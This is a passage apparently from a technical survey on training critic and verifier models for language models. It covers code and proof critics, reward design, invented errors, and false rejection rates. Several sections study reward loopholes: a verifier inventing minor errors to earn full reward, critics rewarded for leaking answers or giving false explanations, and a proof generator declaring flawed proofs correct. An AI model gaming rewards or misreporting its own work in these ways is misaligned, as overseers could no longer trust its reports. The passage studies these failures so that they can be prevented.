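Xie and colleagues then used the same critic to advise GPT-4o, which it had not been trained to advise. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. Five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left the rate unchanged. This is evidence that a weaker model can usefully criticise a stronger one, but the result did not hold on every benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, less than GPT-4o's own critiques (34.8%) or those of the untrained Qwen model (35.4%). On MBPP+, the trained critic made almost no difference.

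### Would more answers be a better use of the computing time?

One round of criticism needs a draft, a critique and a revision, so it takes roughly three times as much compute as a single answer. CTRL's advantage over other critics comes from a fair comparison, because they all use the same number of steps. Its advantage over an unrevised program is less impressive, since the policy could have used the same compute to make extra attempts.

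Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with their summarisation model. To revise a summary with a critique, the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. For comparison, it also revised summaries without a critique, or wrote eight new summaries and kept the one it judged least likely to have a flaw. It could keep its original summary if it judged the revision to be worse.

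Revising with a critique beat a single direct revision only when the model had chosen the critique from several. With roughly equal compute, this method did about as well as picking the best of eight new summaries. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best appeared to do better than either. The results were noisy, and the team concluded that critiques "may not be competitive if controlling for compute". Small models gained nothing from any kind of revision.

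*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes the same comparison for two well-known methods in which a model criticises its own answers without being trained to do so. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls to the model, which is about as much compute as seven independent attempts with a majority vote. With equal compute, repeated attempts did better for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

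Training can change this result. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for mathematics and took majority votes over the revised answers. A vote over any number of draft, critique and revision sequences did better than a vote over three times as many plain answers. So the early doubts apply mainly to untrained critics and to critics that learned by imitation. However, voting works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers do, so it gives no easy way to choose among programs or essays, where a critic might have more to offer.

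### Good verdicts and good advice are different skills

Rewarding a critic based on the revised answer doesn't directly teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Xi and colleagues rewarded only correct revisions, their critic helped preserve right answers but got few wrong ones fixed. They then gave a full reward for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This critic led the policy to fix more wrong answers, but also to abandon more right ones. In both cases, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other.

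Rewarding the change in correctness, instead of the final result, doesn't solve the problem. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind for a critic that helps to detect sarcasm in posts with images. The reward is +1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right one becomes wrong, and 0 otherwise. Within a GRPO group, this gives the same advantages as CTRL's reward, because every critique concerns the same draft. Subtracting the draft's score lowers all the rewards by the same amount, which the advantage formula cancels out. Xi and colleagues also tried rewarding the change, and their critic was just as cautious as before.

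Rewarding the verdict separately did help. Xi and colleagues first trained the critic only to say whether an answer was right. They then rewarded it when the revised answer was correct, with a smaller bonus for a correct verdict. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a policy with seven billion parameters scored 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by their version of CTRL, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic's were right 85.2% of the time. The comparison may be unfair to CTRL, because this version apparently lacked the test-based hints used to train the original critic to judge programs.

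A critic can also give correct verdicts but useless advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. Fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. But the policy scored 15.0% after revising its answers, hardly better than its 14.4% without the critic. The critiques often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and their suggestions were vague or restated the problem.

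Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone brought the revised score to 18.5%, and adding a reward for successful revisions brought it to 21.2%. Some of that additional gain may come from the extra training, since the revision reward was added in a later phase. For a stronger policy that already wrote out long reasoning, the revision reward added about one point on this exam and nothing on two other sets of problems.

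### When the policy gives up a right answer

How much even a good critic helps depends on how the policy responds to criticism. A policy that changes its answer whenever someone objects will lose right answers. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models a science question, replying with a stock comment, and letting them answer again. The comment objected, asked for a check or expressed approval, but contained no information about the question. On a set of biomedical questions, the large model Qwen3-Max changed 4.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 7.0% from right to wrong, so it was less accurate after answering again.

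*ReCrit* trains the policy, with a reward that depends on both answers:

| First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.0 |
| Right → right | +0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | −1.0 |

The first answer affects training here, unlike in *ProCrit*, because each group contains several different first answers to the same question. Correcting a wrong answer has a higher weight than being right both times, which could teach a policy to give wrong first answers. To reduce this risk, training mainly adjusts the second response. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the policy to reconsider, but when the team raised the penalty too far, the policy corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

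Average accuracy across benchmarks in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science rose after the comment from 38.2% to 51.5% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a nine-billion-parameter model. When training rewarded only the correctness of the second answer, the larger model scored 45.0%, so the gain depended on distinguishing between the four outcomes.

The trained models did not, however, become better at keeping right answers. The larger one changed right answers to wrong ones on 4.6% of questions, up from 2.7% before training, but it corrected wrong answers on 13.5%, up from 2.8%. The share of wrong answers it corrected (f) therefore rose from about 0.05 to 0.25, while the share of right answers it kept (k) fell from 0.94 to 0.90. The drop in k came from a separate final model that reads the policy's answers and picks one. Without it, the policy lost right answers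 on only 1.7% of questions, though it also corrected fewer wrong ones.

Since the comments had no content, the policy learned to recheck its own work when prompted. A critic that makes a specific, plausible but false claim would be a harder test.

### Answers that no program can check

CTRL needs tests, and mathematics critics need known final answers. Essays and research reports have neither, so the developer needs another way to judge whether the revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards the critic according to preferences between answers, which extends the method to dialogue and summarisation.

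A better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because a capable policy may improve its answer without following the advice. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the critique from the policy's own ability to revise, using a benchmark of writing tasks. They kept the policy, an eight-billion-parameter model, and its first drafts the same and changed only the feedback. The first drafts scored 72.3 out of 100.

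| Feedback for the revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the critique and revision together | 2.78 |

About a third of the best result came from giving the policy a second try. To train the best critic, the team had a judge model read the task, draft, critique and revision together and assess whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. Rewarding the critic only for better revisions still achieved three-quarters of the gain. That makes sense because GRPO compares critiques of the same draft, so the benefit of a second try largely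 cancels out.

These rewards come from a model's ratings instead of a test, so the critic may learn to steer the policy towards whatever that model rates highly. Kim and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A model from another company chose the same best critique as the judge 89.5% of the time. Three students also compared texts from a policy trained with the new critic's help and a policy trained with the untrained critic's help. By majority vote, they preferred the first policy's text on 35 of 50 tasks and the second's on 7. People could therefore see the improvement, although students can also miss errors in a well-written text.

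### Rewarding a critique that doesn't explain the error

The easiest way for a critic to get a correct revision may be to solve the problem itself and put the solution in the critique. CTRL's instructions forbid direct solutions, but its reward doesn't enforce this.

*DeepCritic* reports that an existing reasoning model, told to stop at the first error when critiquing mathematical solutions, frequently carried on and worked out the right answer. A seven-billion-parameter model that revised its answers using these critiques went from 74.0% to 80.0% on a standard test, compared with 77.2% when it used critiques from *DeepCritic*'s own critic. The model that gave away answers therefore looks like the better critic if judged by revisions alone.

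A critique that only supplies a different answer does no harm if the aim is simply a correct answer. But it leaves a reviewer with two conflicting answers and no explanation of what is wrong with the first, so checking the critique could take as much work as solving the problem.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep one model from giving another the answer. Before fine-tuning their critic, Tang and colleagues filtered out critiques that risked revealing the solution. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes masking any words in the feedback that give the answer away, which is practical when the answer is a number but not when it is a whole program. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes training a model to reword questions before another model answers them, with a penalty if the new wording makes the correct answer much easier to predict. This penalty would be harder to apply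 to a critic, because a good diagnosis also makes the correct answer easier to predict. For example, CriticGPT's comment on the file-access function was helpful partly because it named the Python function to use instead.

A critique can also be rewarded despite a false explanation. Xie and colleagues show a critique of a program that should count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each kind and adds the totals, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. For the string "01" with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. The critique mentions an "overlap", but it also wrongly claims that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends replacing the whole method with nested loops that check each substring.

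That advice produces a correct but slower program. Similar advice may explain why 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's critic ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts. If the slower program finishes in time and passes the tests, the critic receives the full reward, even though one of the errors it reported does not exist.

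## How can a critic be kept from inventing errors?

Invented errors are hard to avoid because a more thorough critic tends to produce more of them. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented error. Models that invented errors more often also caught more real ones.

CriticGPT's full critique of the file-access function has this mixture. Besides the comment on `startswith()`, it criticizes the function for opening files only for reading and for printing error messages, which might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates how serious these points are. Its critique of another program, which encrypts and decrypts text, includes at least one comment about a bug that does not exist.

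A critique that makes more claims is more likely to contain an invented error. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being invented, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one invented error, and one with eight has a 57% chance.

Training can add to the problem if it rewards the verdict without checking the reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how often models are right for the wrong reason. Mathematicians judged 888 proofs written by models and located the errors in the invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted to check the proofs at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it gave reasons that agreed with the mathematicians' for only 55.1% of all the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete account of the error.

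### Searching for a better critique

One remedy needs no further training. Force Sampling Beam Search offsets the caution that CriticGPT learned in RLHF. It makes the critic write more comments, then uses the reward model to choose among the results. The search has four steps:

1. It starts a critique with the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick out part of the answer and comment on it. The model writes four versions.
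2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the end marker from both, deletes the last paragraph if it quotes nothing, and adds another opening mark. The model now has to raise a further point, and it writes four continuations of each critique.
4. The search again keeps the best two, and it repeats the process until it has completed four rounds.

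The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The search then compares all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, and selects the critique with the highest value of

`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score and `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages. The developer chooses `LENGTH_MODIFIER`, a number that sets how much each extra comment is worth. The table shows its effect on three made-up critiques.

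| Critique | Reward model's score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 comments | 1.1 | 1.1 | **1.9** | 3.1 |
| 6 comments | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | **3.3** |

The search returns the short, safe critique when the modifier is 0 and the long one when it is 0.5, even though the reward model scores the long one much lower. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. On natural bugs, critiques became more comprehensive as the modifier rose, but they also contained more false or trivial claims. A developer can therefore adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. Most of the published results use the setting that averages four comments.

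The search works best with a trained critic. When the team applied the same search and reward model to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. The reward model is also limited as a filter because it can't run the code to check whether a bug is real. McAleese and colleagues say the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was "still quite high" even with these methods.

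The team also does not know which point on the curve is best. To find out, a developer would have to collect a separate set of ratings with each setting, train a policy on each set and compare the policies. The team considered this too expensive.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, changed the critic's reward instead. They work at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and trained a verifier to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives the proof a score s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first, the reward was a format term, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a score term:

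$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where s is the mathematicians' score. The formula doesn't mention the problems that the verifier listed. Suppose that a proof is sound except that it omits a simple case, so the mathematicians gave it 0.5. A verifier that can tell something is wrong, but not what, does best by making up a problem. If it reports nothing and gives the proof 1, it earns 0.5. If it invents a minor error and gives the proof 0.5, it earns the full reward of 1. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because inventing an error in a perfect proof leads to a wrong score.

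To close the loophole, the team trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated the first verifier's reports 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. The new reward for the verifier multiplies three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

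The table applies both rewards to the proof with the omitted case, using plausible ratings from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's report | Score given | Old reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the omitted case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a minor error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the omitted case but calls it fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reports no problems | 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 at most |

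The verifier's reward multiplies two terms, so a correct score can't make up for an invented error. But neither term directly rewards a complete list of errors, so a verifier that finds only one of three fatal errors may still earn the full reward.

The team then trained the verifier further with the new reward and also trained it to act as a meta-verifier. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the rise is weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the final verifier invents problems.

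Kong and colleagues tested a similar reward against mathematicians' verdicts. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs, adding one component at a time, and tested each version on 94 proofs held out of training. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than that of DeepSeek's because it could compare each report with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

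| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for the reasons as well | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| … with more annotated hard proofs | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| … with added valid proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| … accepting only if eight passes all accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted only | 36.8% | 20.0% |

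Rewarding the reasons helped the verifier catch invalid proofs but hardly changed how often it rejected valid ones. Even the improvement of about five points is uncertain because there were so few test proofs.

The mix of training examples made a much bigger difference to false alarms. Training on more of the hard proofs that experts had annotated made the verifier reject more proofs, both valid and invalid, apparently because most of the annotated proofs were invalid. The team then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. The share of valid proofs rejected fell from 43.2% to 18.6%.

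### Searching again and checking again

A developer can also use more computing time on each answer. Running the critic several times and keeping every objection finds more real errors but also produces more false objections. Rechecking each objection removes false ones but risks dismissing valid ones. Several systems do both.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts to keep a critic from inventing errors. In their pipeline for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), whose six problems require full proofs, a model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then writes a report on the proof's errors, separating critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes any mistaken items.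 The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. If it disagrees with an objection while revising, the prompt encourages it to make the proof clearer, since the critic may have misunderstood.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. Suppose each check misses a particular error 30% of the time. Five independent checks would all miss it only 0.24% of the time. But if each check objects to a correct proof 10% of the time, that proof has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The review step can remove some of these false objections.

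With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 proofs and chose the best. Huang and Yang say the check rarely missed critical errors but sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would consider obvious as needing justification. They did not measure how often either happened.

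Repeated checks by one model are far from independent. Before Kong and colleagues added the rule of eight passes, their verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the passes had been independent, only 19% of valid proofs would have survived all eight, but 79.4% did. The verifier must therefore have objected to mostly the same proofs each time. This means repetition rejects fewer valid proofs than the simple calculation suggests, but it is also less useful for catching invalid ones, because eight passes together still missed 15% of them.

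Shao and colleagues used both kinds of repetition to label new proofs for training. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and several meta-verifications check each analysis that reports a problem. Such an analysis counts only if most of them support it. If enough of the upheld analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is upheld, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team says the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure.

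Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried to make each check easier. They prompted existing models and did no training. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately. Finally, a "calibrator" reviews the objections and decides which identify errors in the original proof. In one example, a proof shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treats this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The rewrite puts the earlier result next to the step that misuses it, which makes the mismatch easy to see.

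The team compared this method with a single prompt asking the model to check the whole proof. They ran each method eight times on each of 200 proofs of competition problems and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. Both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the new method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When they told the calibrator to treat every objection as true, the method did worse than the single prompt, so splitting up the proof helped only when the objections were rechecked.

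On research mathematics, the new method's main benefit was finding more errors. Barkallah and colleagues tested both methods on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found a total of 24 errors. A single run of the new method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, while the single prompt found 54% with 76% precision. The difference is about three errors, so it could easily be chance.

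*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) also reports a benefit from confirming each flaw before rejecting a proof. In a test on 21 proofs, standard prompting accepted some invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. An agent with a confirmation step found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. It did not approve the other three because they depended on unstated conventions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a stricter version. Its system rejects a solution only if an independent check confirms a reported error. The system is designed to catch as many flawed solutions as possible without exceeding a set limit on the share of valid solutions it rejects.

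### A flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

A second opinion from a similar model is of little use if both models make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. AI agents that were prompted but not specially trained reported a "padding oracle" in the part of OpenSSL that handles encrypted messages. Such a flaw lets an attacker learn about the contents of an encrypted message by sending many altered copies and observing how the software responds to each. More than 80 agents endorsed the finding, including ten assigned to review it.

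The flaw does not exist. The agents had assumed that the software would recover the real key from any altered message that happened to have the right internal format. Only the original message yields the real key. An altered one yields a wrong key, so decryption fails, and the result looks the same as for a badly formatted message. The attacker therefore learns nothing. Another agent, which started without the earlier discussion, settled the question by compiling OpenSSL and running three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values.

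Agarwal then made such a test compulsory. The procedure that emerged from this and other searches has four stages:

- **Stage A:** One agent argues that the reported flaw is real and two try to refute it. Those two see the claim but not the argument for it, so that they don't adopt its assumptions.
- **Stage B:** Two agents argue for the flaw and three against, with different amounts of background information.
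- **Stage C:** Agents run a test that should show the flaw in action, and others try to lower its severity rating.
- **Stage D:** A model from a different company reviews a brief summary of the claim.

Over 31 days and seven targets, the agents proposed about 171 security flaws, and the reviews rejected about 79% of them. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. The surviving findings include four flaws with entries in the public register of security vulnerabilities, one of them not yet disclosed.

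Nobody knows how many of the rejected reports were real, so the 79% is not a measured rate of false alarms. At least one described a real bug, an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2. The agents unanimously rejected it because triggering the bug seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that an attacker could not plausibly deliver. An agent with a different assignment later found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug is now in the public register. Agarwal did not measure recall and relied on human judgment to recover wrongly rejected reports.

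Tests can also mislead. In another search, a program written to demonstrate a leak in a library detected the effects of its own calculations and wrongly confirmed the flaw. Agarwal worked alone, changed the procedure along the way and never tested the stages separately, so it is unclear how much each stage contributes. The OpenSSL case is still good evidence that agreement among copies of a model can't replace a test.

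### How common are false alarms now?

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five general-purpose models with no critic training on more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections. They paired each task with a correct program and a buggy one, and had the models judge whether each program met the task description without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct programs that the models rejected on HumanEval, one of the three collections.

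| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked only for a verdict. This is worrying because critic models are meant to write explanations. For GPT-4o, the share of buggy programs accepted also fell, from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompt made the model stricter more than it improved its ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones.

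Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these wrong rejections by the main reason given. In nearly half (48.2%), the critic claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of these false alarms were invented errors rather than nitpicks.

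False alarms matter even more when most programs are correct. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o caught 97.6% of the buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. At those rates, 79% of its rejections are right if half of all programs are buggy, as in this test, but only 29% are right if one program in ten is buggy.

The study also tested a filter that runs both the original program and the model's "corrected" version. If the original passes the tests, the filter usually overrules the rejection. On MBPP, another of the collections, the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 69.0% to 28.9% and raised the acceptance of buggy programs only slightly. But a big improvement was likely because the filter used the collection's own tests, which largely define what counts as correct there. A developer who already has such tests could run them without a critic.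 Several of the models are also old as of late 2026, and some task descriptions are vague enough that the correctness of a rejected program may be debatable.

Kong and colleagues' benchmark gives more recent figures for proofs. Again, the models in the table were only prompted.

| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
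| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

No model did well on both measures. Claude Opus 4.8 raised few false alarms but accepted most of the invalid proofs, while GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but rejected a fifth of the valid proofs. These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because the team kept proofs on which a model's repeated checks had given conflicting results.

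GPT-5.5's false alarms also differed in kind from those in the code study. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in treating a customary omission or unusual notation as a serious error. Its remarks may have been true, but they did not justify rejecting the proofs. A meta-verifier that checks only whether a reported problem exists would accept such remarks, which is a good reason for DeepSeek's version to also check whether the problem justifies the score.

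Skill at writing proofs did not keep models from inventing errors. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote the best proofs also caught the most errors in other proofs, but they tended to reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs of all the models tested but handled only 53% of the valid proofs correctly.

Using formal verification software does not remove the problem either. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean, a program that verifies proofs in a formal language, to check proofs written in ordinary language. Of the 56 proofs from its user studies that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

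## How does a critique become a training signal for the policy?

A critique, however accurate, changes the policy only if a developer turns it into something that a training algorithm can use to adjust the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods for doing this by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from the full text down to a single number. Four methods are common.

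| What happens to the critique | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|
| A rater reads it before grading the answer | The score of a reward model fitted to the grades |
| The policy uses it to revise the answer | The revised answer |
| The critic ends it with a score | The score |
| The policy trains on the feedback itself | The critique's text, or answers written after reading it |

### A better-informed rater

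In the original plan for critics, a rater reads the critique and then grades the answer, and the grade helps train a reward model. In the earlier example, seven in ten raters chose a polished answer with a subtle error over the correct one, which put its reward about 0.85 higher. If a critique points out the error and four of those seven change their minds, only three in ten choose the flawed answer. Its reward is then about 0.85 lower, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the correct answer instead.

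Saunders and colleagues found that raters gave model-written summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 unaided and 4.9 when they could see critiques. But a lower average doesn't by itself improve training. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only the differences between answers, so critiques that took 0.7 off every grade would have no effect. Critiques help if they lower the grades of flawed answers more than those of sound ones, and they do harm if they invent errors that lower the grades of sound answers.

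### A revised answer to imitate

Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early example of training on revisions. Anthropic wanted a model to refuse harmful requests without having people label harmful answers, so it wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model criticise its own answers against them.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and the model explains how. The developers then prompt the same model to identify how its answer conflicts with one of the principles, and to rewrite the answer to remove the problem. After repeating these steps, they fine-tune a model on the request and the final revision. They leave out the first answer and the critique, so the model learns to give the better answer straight away. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace the raters' judgments of harmfulness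 in RLHF.

This method needs few human labels, but the revisions can only be as good as the model's own judgment of what is wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that when one model both writes and judges the training examples, its systematic biases may grow from one round to the next.

### A score with reasons behind it

The critic can also act as the reward model, like the generative reward models described earlier. It generates its reasoning before its verdict, but only the verdict reaches the policy. Li and colleagues, whose checklist method trains such models, list earlier models including Prometheus and GenRM from 2024 and, more recently, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1.

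The quality of a critique can affect the policy even though the policy never sees the critique. Li and colleagues trained copies of a four-billion-parameter policy against different reward models and tested them on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. The policy scored 84.8% before training. Its score fell to 83.7% with a reward model trained only to choose the better answer, and rose to 87.1% with the checklist model. These differences are small, but they can't be due to a judge's preferences because a program does the scoring.

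### DeepSeek's reward for admitting a flaw

Shao and colleagues used the scoring route to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs. At first, the policy, which they call the proof generator, simply received the verifier's score for each proof. They then asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response. It tended to declare its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made an honest self-assessment part of the reward:

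$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout, as in the verifier's own reward, and $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, s (0, 0.5 or 1). The self-assessment score depends on how close the generator's own score, s′, is to the verifier's, and on the meta-verification rating of its written analysis:

$$R_{\text{self}} = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

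The table gives the reward for several responses, assuming that the analysis gets a perfect rating whenever its score is right.

| Proof | Generator's own verdict | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Minor flaw | Minor flaw | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor flaw | Correct | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 at most | 0.38–0.50 |
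| Correct | Correct | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

A proof with a fatal flaw gets some reward if its self-assessment identifies the flaw, but much less than a correct proof gets even with a mistaken self-assessment. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes, and can't do well by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws.

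However, the reward can favour declaring a proof correct even when the policy is far from certain. Suppose a proof is correct with probability p and fatally flawed otherwise. Leaving aside the meta-verification rating, the average reward for the self-assessment is 0.24p if the policy declares the proof correct and 0.24(1 − p) if it declares it flawed. Declaring it correct therefore gives the higher average reward whenever p exceeds one half. Any further incentive for caution has to come from the meta-verification rating, which can penalise a written analysis that overlooks a flaw.

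Self-assessment also lets the generator keep working on a proof. In one test, the team gave the generator its previous proof and assessment and asked it to fix the flaws, up to seven times. On 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average grade rose with the number of attempts, though the team's own verifier did the grading.

For the hardest contests, the team used a much larger search. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. Each round took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported problems. The generator then wrote a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

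Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The results show that a verifier's scores can train a strong proof writer, but not how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the team did not report results for a generator trained without it.

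### Labels for the next verifier

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new examples of them. At first, experts labelled new proofs with the help of several analyses from the verifier. Shao and colleagues noticed that the experts were mostly checking problems the verifier had reported, which is the meta-verifier's job and easier than finding problems from scratch. They therefore automated the labelling, using the repeated analyses and meta-verifications described earlier.

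The procedure can improve the verifier because many analyses of a proof together find more errors than a single analysis does. If the verifier finds a particular gap in one analysis out of ten, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it. If the meta-verifications confirm enough reports of the gap, the proof gets a low score, and training on that score makes the verifier more likely to find such gaps.

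If the verifier's analyses of a flawed proof identify no valid problem, the procedure labels the proof as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it. This is a real concern because Kong and colleagues found that repeated checks by one model tend to miss the same errors.

### Learning from the words

A score measures how good an answer is without showing what to change. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the policy learn from the content of critiques, assuming it would receive none once in use.

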